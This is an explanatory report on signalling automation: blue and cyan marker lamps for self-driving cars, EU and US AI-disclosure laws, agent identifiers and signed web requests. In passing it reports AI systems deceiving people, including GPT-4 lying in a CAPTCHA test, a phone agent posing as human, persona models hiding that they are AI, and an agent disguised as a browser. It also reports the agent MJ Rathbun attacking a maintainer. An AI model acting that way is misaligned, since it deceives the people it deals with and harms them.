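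The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then banned the lights on new vehicles from July 27, 2026. The public found out two days later, when a car blogger leaked the ministry's notice on the social media site Weibo. An insider at Geely, one of China's largest carmakers, confirmed to Chinese media that the company had received the notice. Cars already on the road apparently kept their lights.

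On the day of the leak, the state-affiliated China Automotive Standardization Research Institute said that carmakers had used blue lights excessively and improperly, and that a new national standard was under revision, but it did not directly confirm the ban. Zeng Qinglin, general manager of the car brand Yijing, posted his own view of the reasons for the ban. The table lists each reason that Sixth Tone reports and adds whether a better lamp could fix the problem.

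| Problem | Who raised it | Could a better lamp fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Glare that distracts others at night | The institute; Zeng also mentioned light pollution | Yes, with a limit on brightness |
| No common rules for brightness and flicker | Zeng | Yes, with a technical standard |
| Turn signals that sometimes glow blue | Sixth Tone | Yes, by keeping the two lights apart |
| Other drivers cutting in or following closely | The institute; Zeng mentioned only cutting in | No, because a clearer lamp would make the car easier to pick out |

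China's lighting standard didn't address any of these problems. It permitted only white, red, yellow and amber signal lights and had no provisions for blue ones. Each carmaker had designed its own. The first three problems would therefore justify a standard as easily as a ban, and the ban may be temporary if the revised standard allows some version of the light. Potter reports that China is studying ways to identify vehicles with higher levels of automation.

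### Did the lights make other drivers cut in?

Zeng wrote that drivers who see blue lights ahead know that the car is using an assistance system and "deliberately cut in, assuming the system will brake automatically". The car then brakes suddenly and startles its driver. The institute said that cars with the lights were more likely to be cut off or followed closely, which increased the risk of accidents.

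Sixth Tone cites no data for either statement. Both sources could have evidence, because a standards institute may see test results and a carmaker hears customers' complaints. But a driver who has been cut off can only guess why the other driver did it, and is more likely to blame the blue light after hearing that explanation from others.

Zeng's explanation is plausible. In the experiments described earlier, some drivers left shorter gaps in front of cars they took to be automated, although others left longer gaps or made no distinction. None of those experiments tested a blue lamp in Chinese traffic. Zeng's explanation also covers only half of what the institute reported, because trusting a car to brake is no reason to follow it closely. Impatience with a slow car would explain the close following more simply.

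Other drivers could cut in more often in front of cars using driver assistance, even without a light. If the system keeps a longer distance from the car ahead than local drivers do, others will move into the gap, as the man in the red car did when he wedged himself between two of Google's test cars. To measure the light's effect, researchers would have to compare cars using the same system with the light on and off.

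The following figures are invented to show the difference this makes.

| How the car is driving | Times cut off per 1,000 km |
|---|---|
| By hand, light off | 40 |
| Driver assistance, light off | 60 |
| Driver assistance, light on | 65 |

The last row has 25 more cases than the first. The light caused 5 of them and the system's driving style caused the other 20, so banning the light would do little to reduce cutting in. Someone who compared only those two rows would wrongly attribute all 25 to the light. If the middle row were 42 instead of 60, the light would account for 23 of the 25, and the ban would prevent most of them.

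Chinese carmakers could have measured the light's effect by switching it on for a random half of the trips on which drivers used the assistance system, then using the cars' cameras to count how often other drivers pulled in close ahead. The ban gives researchers another way to measure it, because cars sold just before and just after July 27 may differ in little except the light.

### What if cars that can't drive themselves use the same color?

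Smith had raised a different objection to such lights before the ban. At a shopping mall in China, he saw cars from more than one manufacturer with turquoise lamps beside the headlights, along the bumper or on the side mirrors, though all of them had only Level 2 driver assistance. Smith pointed out that if any car can show the color without an automated driving system in control, a police officer or pedestrian can't use it to tell whether the person inside should be watching the road.

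Suppose 100 cars in a city are showing turquoise lamps, and 10 are driving themselves while 90 are using driver assistance. An officer who took the lamp to mean that nobody needed to watch the road would be wrong about 90 of them. The mistake could be dangerous, because the officer might ignore a driver who was looking at a phone when they needed to be watching the road.

The lamps can mislead in this way even when they work as their makers intended. Li Auto's light correctly showed that a system was in use, but a bystander can't tell from a plain colored light whether the system is only helping the driver or driving without anyone needing to watch the road. Drivers who cut in because they expected the car to brake may have made a similar mistake, by trusting a driver assistance system as if it were fully responsible for the driving.

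Smith thought it unlikely that the public associated turquoise with automated driving yet, so he mainly wanted to keep the color available. At the time, he had seen hardly any personal vehicles with such lamps lit on public roads. He urged regulators to watch for the color on new, imported and modified vehicles. Some regulators already had rules against other ways of misleading people about automation. China's ministry had told developers of driver assistance not to exaggerate its capabilities, and a 2024 British law prohibits marketing likely to cause confusion about them.

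Smith also noticed a Chinese robotaxi with similar lamps, and didn't know whether they stayed on when a person was driving. If they did, they would identify the type of vehicle rather than whether it was driving itself, and other road users would take some human drivers for machines.

### How do the UN and US plans compare?

Rule-makers at the United Nations and in the United States have drafted standards that would reserve the color for automated driving. At the UN, a task force on signals for automated vehicles (TF AVSR) is doing the work and reports to a group of government and industry experts on vehicle lighting. TF AVSR's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025) records a meeting of that group in October 2025. The experts from France, Japan and an association of European parts suppliers wanted lamps visible from every direction, so that pedestrians and other road users, not only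 the police, could see them. The Japanese expert urged the group to be ready by mid-2026, when a separate UN regulation on automated driving was due.

GTB, an international body of lighting experts, followed on June 1, 2026 with draft specifications titled *ADS marker lamps* (2026). ADS stands for automated driving system. The draft would require front and rear lamps on automated cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The rules for side lamps would depend on the vehicle's length. UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a proposal dated September 7, recommends front and rear lamps but leaves side lamps optional. It also covers trailers that automated vehicles tow.

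In the US, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, announced a proposal on October 23, 2026, to amend its lighting standard, No. 108, to allow cyan marker lamps. The lamps would be optional for manufacturers. SlashGear's *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars* (2026) explains that the agency calls this an "if equipped" standard, meaning that the rules apply only to vehicles that have the lamps.

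| | UN drafts | US proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Are lamps required? | Yes at the front and rear, in the June draft | No |
| Side lamps | Optional in the September proposal | One or two on each side, if the vehicle has marker lamps |
| Color | Blue-green turquoise | Cyan, a blue-green |
| When the lamps are on | Only in fully automated mode | Only when the system is driving and no occupant is expected to watch the road |
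| Steady or flashing | Steady, but dimmer at night | Steady |
| Minimum height | 250 mm | 15 inches (381 mm) |
| Stage reached | Proposal, September 2026 | Proposal, with comments due November 25, 2026 |

Both plans would rule out the way Chinese carmakers used their blue lights. Under the US proposal, the lamps must go off as soon as an occupant is expected to monitor the driving, so a car using driver assistance could not show them. The UN draft requires the lamps to switch on automatically and prohibits manual switching, so a driver could not turn them on to avoid police attention while looking at a phone.

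The drafts also deal with two of the other Chinese complaints. GTB's specifications limit front lamps to 300 candela by day and 125 at night, which should reduce glare. UNECE's proposal would let manufacturers combine the marker lamp with the turn signal if the marker lamp goes off on the side where the turn signal is flashing. The US proposal would require marker lamps to be visually separate from other lights and to switch on and off together. Combined lights that met the UN rule would therefore break the US one, though a manufacturer could satisfy both by keeping the lights separate.

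Because the lamps must stay steady under both plans, manufacturers could not make them flash to offer a pedestrian the right of way. This keeps their meaning simple, but people would still have to judge from a car's movement whether it was about to yield or drive on.

Neither plan is based on evidence that marker lamps prevent crashes. UNECE's proposal aims to improve social acceptance, help with traffic management and enforcement, and let emergency vehicles pass smoothly. NHTSA said a shared signal might help others recognize how a vehicle is operating, but it has not quantified any safety benefit. The agency said it had too little information to require the lamps on all automated vehicles (Ward, 2026, *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps*).

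The US proposal is also part of an effort to remove rules that make it harder to sell vehicles without manual controls. NHTSA had earlier listed its lighting standard among those it planned to change for such vehicles. The same October notice would limit certain requirements for turn signals, hazard lights and headlamp controls to vehicles a person can drive. Making the lamp mandatory would have added a requirement to a package meant to reduce them. NHTSA wanted a standard for the lamp to avoid a patchwork of different lights that could confuse or distract other drivers, which is roughly what happened in China.

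When marker lamps are optional, a missing lamp is less informative than a lit one. Suppose 20 of every 100 cars in a city are driving themselves and half of those have lamps. A lit lamp reliably identifies 10 of them. The other 10 are among the 90 cars without lamps, so someone who assumes that every unlit car has a human driver will be wrong about 11% of the time. If lamps were mandatory and always worked, that assumption would always be right.

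Without any lamps, the same person would have been wrong about 20% of the cars, so optional lamps would still help. But they could also make people overconfident about unlit cars. A pedestrian who has learned that self-driving cars have cyan lights may stop looking for roof sensors or an empty driver's seat. Potter notes that one robotaxi company could fit the lamps while another left them off, and both would comply. In a city where the largest operator didn't use them, most self-driving cars would be unlit.

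Neither plan was law yet. US safety proposals often take several months or more after the comment period to become final, according to Claims Journal. The UN task force was still working on its requirements in September, after the mid-2026 date the Japanese expert had wanted to meet. Even a finished UN regulation would apply only in countries that adopt it. Japan and most of Europe adopt UN regulations under an agreement that does not include the United States or China.

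## What must online agents disclose, and to whom?

A marker lamp on a self-driving car would be visible to everyone on the street, but a label on an email informs only the recipient. Lawmakers therefore have to decide who is entitled to online disclosure as well as what it must include. The European Union gives this right to almost anyone who deals directly with an AI system. US states mostly limit it to interactions involving purchases, voting or companion chatbots.

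An AI agent might have the job of improving scientific software and telling people about its work. It might email a stranger who helps run a volunteer project, answer a question in a public discussion thread, and submit code for the project's maintainers to accept or reject. It isn't selling anything or campaigning for anyone. Everyone it deals with could mistake it for a person, and so could anyone who reads the thread without posting.

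### What does EU law require?

The EU's disclosure rules, in Article 50 of its AI Act, have applied since August 2, 2026. A law amending the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, but the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI took effect on schedule. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking the systems' output.

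The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses one for anything other than purely personal purposes. Three of the duties in Article 50 matter for the example.

| Duty | Who must act | Whom it should inform | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with an AI | Provider | People who deal with the system directly | A notice they can see or hear |
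| Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Provider | Anyone exposed to the content | A machine-readable mark, and a way to detect it |
| Label deepfakes and some published text | Deployer | Anyone exposed to the content | A visible or audible label |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

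In the Commission's view, an agent that may deal with people must disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. But the first duty in Article 50 mentions only the interaction with an AI system, so a court could decide that naming the person behind the agent is optional. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will meet. When they can't, the Commission expects them to design it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

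The notice must come no later than the first interaction. The Commission's examples include a label at the top of an email and a spoken statement at the start of a conversation, which is roughly what Google promised after its Duplex demonstration. It is not enough to put a line in the terms and conditions, call the system an "assistant", or add a mark that only software can read. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the system must also disclose what it is when someone asks or seems confused.

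Providers don't have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI when this is obvious. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. People can know that chatbots exist and still not recognize one. A code assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot doesn't. This strict limit is reasonable given the experiments described earlier, in which people trying to identify the machine often judged it to be the human.

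There are exceptions for police work and for systems that exist only for scientific research. The Commission's example of exempt research is a study of whether people can tell a talking AI from a person. The secret Reddit experiment might have qualified too, although research ethics rules would still have applied.

### How does the example fare in the EU?

The stranger who receives the email is entitled to a notice, even though the agent wrote first. The duty would not apply if the agent had only drafted the email and a person had properly reviewed and sent it, because the stranger would be dealing with that person.

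In the public thread, the person whose question the agent answers is entitled to a notice, as is anyone else who starts an exchange with it, but someone who only reads the thread is not. The European Commission counts passive readers among the people the other two duties protect, though those duties may not give them anything they would see.

Providers must put a mark in generated text that is meant for software to read. The Commission considers a reader first exposed to this information when the reader decides to check the content with a detection tool. Readers who don't suspect a post won't check it. Nobody on the Reddit forum raised the concern that AI had written the replies there, so a hidden mark probably would not have helped.

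The visible label is required only for text that aims to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as health, politics or consumer safety. A comment about how a library draws charts probably wouldn't qualify, but one about how a diet affects a disease might. Even then, the deployer doesn't have to label the text if a person has checked its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Individuals who run an agent for purely personal reasons don't have to label its text either.

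The simplest way to tell people that an agent is answering them is to label its post. Everyone can see the label, so it may also help people who read without replying.

The maintainers are entitled to know that they are dealing with an agent, because the Commission lists coding agents among the systems that can interact with people. The code doesn't need a machine-readable mark, and neither do comments that are integral to it. AI-written code can therefore move between projects with no sign that an AI wrote it, even if the agent identified itself to the first maintainers who reviewed it.

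MJ Rathbun, the agent that published a post attacking the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh, was open about being an AI. But its operator stayed anonymous, so it would have failed the Commission's second requirement, to disclose whom the agent is acting for. Shambaugh needed that disclosure more than the first, because he already knew the post came from an AI but didn't know who could stop the agent.

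It is less clear who would have been breaking the law. The provider has the duty to inform people, and a hobbyist who merely uses the agent does not. Providers who publish a whole AI system as free software still have this duty, but those who publish only a component are exempt. If a hobbyist combines free software with a company's language model and writes the agent's instructions, at least three parties could be the provider, namely the software's publisher, the company and the hobbyist.

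### When must a bot identify itself in California?

California's law is older and much narrower. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies only if several conditions hold at once:

- A person uses a bot to communicate or interact with someone in California online.
- The person intends to mislead that someone about the bot's artificial identity.
- The purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication.
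- The deception is meant to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Under California's bot law, anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously avoids liability. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) explains that the law treats an automated account as a bot only if a person is behind none, or almost none, of what it does and posts. An account shared by a person and an AI agent may not count as a bot if both post regularly.

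The agent in the example has no duty to disclose anything under this law, because it isn't selling anything or promoting a candidate. An agent that sold software while passing for a person might also comply if it described the product truthfully, since the law applies only when there is intent to deceive people about both the agent's identity and the content of its messages.

California's law could apply if the agent posed as a satisfied customer in the thread, but somebody would have to prove what its operator intended. That is harder when the operator gives the agent a general goal and doesn't read what it posts, as MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have done. The more freely an agent acts, the weaker its posts are as evidence of its operator's intent.

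The law may protect silent readers when its other conditions hold, because it requires a disclosure that informs people with whom the bot "communicates or interacts", and a public post arguably communicates with everyone who reads it. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) concludes that state laws of this kind appear to cover only one-to-one interactions between chatbots and consumers. That reading concerns commerce and seems too narrow for election bots, which mostly try to influence voters through public posts.

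A bill to amend the law, AB 410, stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

### What do newer state laws add?

In Maine, a business that uses a chatbot or other computer technology in trade with a consumer must give clear notice if its use could mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are dealing with a human (Maine Legislature, 2025). The statute does not require proof of intent, and DLA Piper notes that it does not require proof that a consumer was actually misled. New Jersey requires notice at the start of an interaction, but only when a bot is selling or advertising merchandise or real estate.

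Utah Code's *Required disclosures* (2025) requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI in a consumer transaction if the customer makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to know. Doctors, lawyers and other regulated professionals must disclose this without being asked in some sensitive situations. The law firm Wiley, in *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, says a business can avoid penalties if its AI discloses that it is AI at the start of the interaction and throughout.

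The difference between rules like Maine's and Utah's would have mattered to the customer who emailed Cursor and got an invented policy from its support agent, "Sam". A rule like Maine's would probably have required a notice in the reply. Under a rule like Utah's, the customer would have had to ask. That helps people who already suspect they are dealing with an AI, but this customer did not.

Many of the newest laws concern companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Twelve states have passed such laws, and those in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). New York requires a disclosure at the start of an interaction and reminders during long ones. These laws protect the chatbot's users, who generally chose to use it, and not strangers whom an agent contacts.

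Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices in general. According to DLA Piper, this can require a company to disclose that it uses a chatbot if customers would not expect one and its presence would likely affect their decisions.

The table applies the laws to the original example, in which the agent is neither selling nor campaigning.

| Person affected | EU | California | Maine and Utah |
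|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who gets the email | Entitled to a notice | No duty | No duty |
| Person the agent answers in the thread | Entitled to a notice | No duty | No duty |
| Silent reader of the thread | Visible label only for some text on matters of public interest | No duty | No duty |
| Maintainers who review the code | Entitled to a notice, but the code needs no mark | No duty | No duty |

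### Has anyone enforced these laws?

No penalty appears to have been publicly reported under Article 50, California's bot law, or the Maine and Utah rules. Article 50 is only four months old. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified incidents at AI laboratories, rather than undisclosed chatbots, as the first test of the EU's AI rules.

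In the EU, a company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities.

California's law has been in force since July 2019, so its lack of reported cases is more significant. The intent it requires is hard to prove, and Mondaq's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes that the law gives individuals no right to sue under it, though they might try to use the state's unfair competition law. The most convincing bots are also the least likely to be detected, as with the incident counts discussed earlier.

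### Account labels and agent identifiers

The most direct technical way to disclose automation is to label the account. X and Mastodon let the owner of an automated account mark it as one, and GitHub puts a "bot" badge on registered apps. Everyone who sees the account can see the label, including people who read without replying. But labeling usually depends on the owner's cooperation, and an agent that logs in to an ordinary GitHub account gets no badge. If a person sometimes uses the account too, the label doesn't show which posts that person wrote.

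A label that reads only "automated" also leaves out who is responsible. *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as each aircraft has a registration number. People who encountered the agent could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most warranted where AI systems can have a large impact, such as when they contact real people.

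In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a related paper from the same year, Chan and colleagues described how an identifier could be attached to an agent's actions, for instance as a watermark in its output or as information sent with a request. The identifier could link to a record of the system the agent runs on and the people or companies behind it.

If MJ Rathbun had carried an identifier, Shambaugh could have reported the agent to the issuer instead of waiting six days for the operator to come forward. The issuer could have contacted or suspended the operator without publishing a name, which would also protect users who have good reasons for staying private. This would work only if somebody kept the records and answered complaints. An operator who wanted to avoid responsibility could leave the identifier off, unless sites refused to deal with agents that had none.

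The identifier must also be hard to copy, or one agent could pose as another. The European Commission suggests that agents disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible, and mentions credentials stored in the EU's digital identity wallets as one option.

### How does a signed web request work?

Every web request can include a line of text, called the user agent, that names the browser or program making it. An AI agent's operator can put anything there, so the agent can present itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Sites can also compare the visitor's network address with a list of addresses that the operator publishes, but this fails when many customers share the same cloud servers or the agent runs on a user's own computer.

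Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for proving which operator a request comes from. Engineers from companies including Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Google have been drafting it at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet standards. It relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures, and anyone can check those signatures with the public key:

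signature = Sign(private key, text)

Verify(public key, text, signature) = valid or invalid

It is practically impossible to produce a valid signature without the private key. Signing and checking a request takes these steps:

1. The operator creates the two keys and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard location on its own website.
2. When the agent is about to request a page, its software assembles a short text. This names the site it is visiting and the location of the directory, identifies the key, and gives the times at which the signature was created and will expire.
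3. The software signs the text with the private key. It attaches the signature to the request, along with the information needed to rebuild the text.
4. The website's server checks that the signature has not expired, then gets the public key from the operator's directory or from a saved copy.
5. The server rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. The check fails if anyone has changed the signed details or copied the signature from a request to another site.
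6. The server decides whether to admit the agent, limit what it can do or turn it away.

An eavesdropper could still copy a signature and quickly resend it to the same site. To prevent this, the agent can include a number that it uses only once, and the server can reject any number it has already received.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the operator's private key, but not which customer the agent is working for or whether the operator is honest. A missing signature shows even less, because human visitors don't sign their requests, and neither do agents whose operators haven't adopted the standard.

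Readers also don't see the signature. When the agent in the example posts in the public thread, the forum's server can verify the request and then store the comment as ordinary text, so readers see only an account name and the comment. The forum could label every post that arrived with a valid signature, but the proposed standard doesn't require it to. If a company such as Cloudflare checks requests on the forum's behalf, the forum itself may not see the signature.

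The stranger who gets the email is even less likely to benefit, because the standard covers web requests, and email travels between mail servers by other means. If the agent used a webmail site, that site could check the signature but would not normally pass the result on to the recipient. The maintainers would likewise depend on the site that hosts their project to show them the result. EU law treats disclosure to machines and disclosure to people separately. The European Commission does not require a machine-readable mark on web requests, because they are not meant for people to read, and a mark that people can't perceive does not satisfy the duty to inform them.

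### Do agents identify themselves in practice?

Many developers don't document whether their agents disclose that they are AI. Leon Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026. For 21 of them, they found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default to users or third parties that it was an AI. Seven agents had stable, published user agent names and network addresses that websites could use to recognize them. Six used names resembling Chrome's and addresses like those of ordinary users.

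The index shows what developers publish more reliably than what their agents do, since an agent may identify itself even if no document says so. It also predates the EU's duty, which may have changed some developers' practice. But a website needs published details to recognize an agent, and developers had published none for most of the 30 agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, which shows that signing is practical for a widely used product.

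### Do models admit to being AI when asked?

EU and Utah law both give weight to what happens when a person asks whether they are dealing with a machine. A language model's answer depends heavily on its instructions. In a 2024 test, Wired instructed a phone agent from the company Bland AI to pose as a human caller from a doctor's office, and the agent told the person it called that it was human. GPT-4 told a similar lie in the CAPTCHA test without being instructed to.

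Alex Diep's 2025 paper, *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, reports a larger test. Diep told 16 openly available models to act as professionals such as a neurosurgeon or a financial adviser, then asked them, over 19,200 trials, where their expertise came from. The share of answers in which a model disclosed that it was an AI ranged from about 3% for one model to 74% for another, and larger models did not reliably disclose more often. When first asked, models acting as financial advisers disclosed in roughly a third of cases, but those acting as neurosurgeons did so in fewer than 4%.

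These figures come from models that developers have since replaced. They also probably understate how often the models would disclose that they are AI if asked outright, because a question about someone's training is less direct than "Are you a human?" But a patient is more likely to ask a supposed surgeon about medical training than about being a machine. Utah's law for ordinary sales would not count the training question as a clear and unambiguous request. The Commission's standard might cover it, because the question suggests the person is mistaken about whom they are talking to.

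Diep also found that explicit permission to disclose raised the disclosure rate from about 24% to 66%. This suggests that many of the models could have answered honestly but were keeping to the role instead. A developer or operator can therefore greatly increase disclosure by changing a few lines of instructions, and an operator who wants the agent to pass for a person can reduce it as much in the same way.

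### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that did not identify itself. Their public dispute began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). The agent is part of Perplexity's Comet browser and can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon alleged that the agent was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser and that Perplexity had refused requests to make it identify itself. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has the same permissions as the customer and does not need to identify itself separately.

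Both companies had commercial reasons for their positions. When an agent identifies itself to a store such as Amazon, the store can investigate the agent's mistakes, but it can also easily block the agent to shut out a competitor.

A federal court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from the site, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). It also said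 that a ban would "impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10, the court left in place the August ruling, which allows Perplexity to keep shopping on Amazon for its users (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

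The court was deciding, under hacking laws, whether to block the agent while the case continued, so Rijo goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. Hacking laws regulate access to computers and don't determine whether an agent has to disclose what it is. Amazon could still win the case or find technical ways to keep the agent out.

The dispute concerns what Perplexity must disclose to Amazon, but the agent's purchases also affect the independent merchants who sell through Amazon. A merchant who gets an unusual order may wonder what the customer was thinking. Even if Comet's agent identified itself with every request, the merchant would learn that software had placed the order only if Amazon passed that information on.

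## Should automated agents signal what they are?

Whether to tell an Amazon merchant that software placed an order depends on why the merchant needs the information. The merchant may want to predict whether the goods will be returned, may simply want to know whether a person chose them, or may need someone to contact about a mistake. Advocates of signaling often treat these reasons as one, but each requires different information.

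### The case for signaling

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015), in *Turing's Red Flag*, proposed a law requiring designers to make sure that people are unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and that the system identifies itself at the start of any interaction, even with another machine. The name comes from a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh concedes that the old law restricted vehicles more than safety required and that the railways profited from it, but he thinks the public had a right to a warning while it adjusted to a new technology. Parliament dropped the rule in 1896, and Walsh accepts that society may one day repeal a red flag law for AI too.

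He compares his proposal to a California law, signed in 2004, that bans displaying toy guns in public unless they are transparent or brightly colored, so that police don't mistake them for real ones. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a driver who recognizes an automated car still has to know how such cars behave, whereas an officer who recognizes a toy gun already knows that it can't shoot.

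Some of the expectations in Walsh's own driving examples would mislead a driver today. He suggests we could expect an automated car to stop when the light changes, slow down at a diversion, and not pull out aggressively at a four-way intersection when another car has the right of way. He also suggests we could follow one in fog without leaving extra room, because its radar would show that the road was clear. But Waymo's cars have learned to set off from a four-way stop alongside another car, and the self-driving cars in Brown's recordings often halted for minor oddities, which is a good reason to leave more room in fog.

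Dennett, who had defended the intentional stance as a way to predict machines, later called for a much harsher law. In an Atlantic essay quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he calls programs that pass for human "counterfeit people" and proposes outlawing both making them and passing them along. Counterfeit money harms even people who never accept a fake note, because everyone has to start checking. Dennett similarly expects counterfeit people to do enormous damage to human trust, even if we learn to expose them. He also worries that they will exploit people's fears to win support for policies that make the public easier to manipulate, which would undermine democratic consent. He proposes a watermark like the pattern that protects banknotes from copying. Phones, computers and televisions would detect it and warn their users, and anyone who disabled it would face "horrific penalties".

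Some readers of Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, argued that Dennett had little ground for calling a program counterfeit if, as he held, it is useful to treat the program as though it had beliefs. Others replied that he never equated people with systems we can predict by treating them this way, an approach he called the intentional stance. The approach also works on a chess computer, which isn't presented as a person.

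### What information does each reason call for?

To correct a prediction, a bystander needs to know what the agent is about to do, or at least how similar agents usually behave. Harel and Marron point out that people who know they are dealing with a machine may be able to look up its make, model and software, and they expect these people to draw on what others have learned about it. A restaurant that gets calls from the same booking agent every week has time to do this, but a pedestrian does not.

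People have a right to know what they are dealing with, even if knowing does not help them predict its behavior. Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) describes a hypothetical debt collector who shows no sympathy when someone pleads and only repeats a menu of repayment options. Someone who learned that the collector was a bot might be less angry, or might stop pleading. Walsh suspects that most people playing online poker would want to know if an opponent was a program that never tired. The word "automated" is enough to inform them, as long as it comes before they have put in much time, trust or feeling.

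Holding someone responsible requires a name, or a number that leads to one. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) quotes a set of principles for robots that separately call for a robot's machine nature to be transparent and for a named person to be legally responsible for it. The paper proposes enforcing the second principle with a register of legal custodians, like the one for motor vehicles. As with the agent identifiers described earlier, passersby wouldn't need to see the custodian's name.

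A signal can serve one purpose and fail another. MJ Rathbun disclosed that it was an AI agent but not who ran it. A self-driving car with a license plate but no marker lamp can be traced to its operator, but bystanders have no signal that it is driving itself.

### Objections to labels

Labeling a car as automated can encourage other drivers to take advantage of it. In the experiments and interviews described earlier, some drivers cut in more readily on cars they took to be automated, though others kept away. But a company can make its cars less tempting to exploit by changing how they drive, and the passenger in an exploited car usually loses only a few seconds, while a pedestrian who misjudges an unlabeled car may be seriously hurt. A trial that switched the lamps on and off at random, like the one suggested for China's blue lights, could settle whether labels do more good than harm if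 it counted near-collisions as well as cut-ins. It would have to run for months to give people time to adapt.

Disclosure can also destroy cooperation that would have benefited both sides, as it did when people played the prisoner's dilemma with bots. Stanford HAI raises the harder case of an automated crisis counselor that can help only if the caller believes a human is listening. Defenders of disclosure can reply that nobody is entitled to win trust by deception, and that people can sometimes agree beforehand to be deceived. Harel and Marron suggest that hiding a machine's identity may be ethical when it helps to train a therapist. The trainee could agree in advance to practice with partners who might be machines, but a caller in crisis cannot. To judge the counselor case, we would need to know whether callers who are told the truth fare worse, and whether the difference shrinks as people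 get used to such services.

Labels may be hardest on people who rely on automated help, such as a blind person who uses an agent to read websites. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how 10,000 of the most popular websites treat an agent that identifies itself. They requested the same pages under the name of an ordinary browser and under the name of ChatGPT's page-reading agent, changing nothing else. The agent got the same page as the browser on 74% of sites, a different page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Only 5.7% of sites refused an unknown bot, so many were reacting to the AI name in particular. The refusals changed what agents told their users on most of the affected pages.

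However, the researchers were only claiming to be ChatGPT, and site operators have reason to distrust a visitor that can't prove that claim. Anthropic's real agent, which connects from an address the company publishes, could access 77% of the pages that had blocked the researchers' imitation of it. Proof of identity would therefore remove much of the penalty, at least for companies that websites already recognize.

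A more specific label could also help. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025) suggested that a machine could describe itself as an AI translating for someone who doesn't speak the language. The listener would then know that a person was behind the words. Researchers could test this by sending the same request with no label, an "AI" label and a more specific label, then comparing the replies.

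People may also stop noticing labels. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that labels in chat windows can lose their effect as users get used to them. The risk is greatest if the same label covers both an agent acting alone and a person who used software to correct their spelling, because the label will then seldom matter to the reader. Drivers see brake lights constantly but still respond to them, because the lights usually call for a response. A label reserved for agents that act on their own would be more likely to keep its meaning. To find out, researchers would have to check whether people still notice the label and act on it months later, because an experiment with people seeing it for the first time can't show whether the effect lasts.

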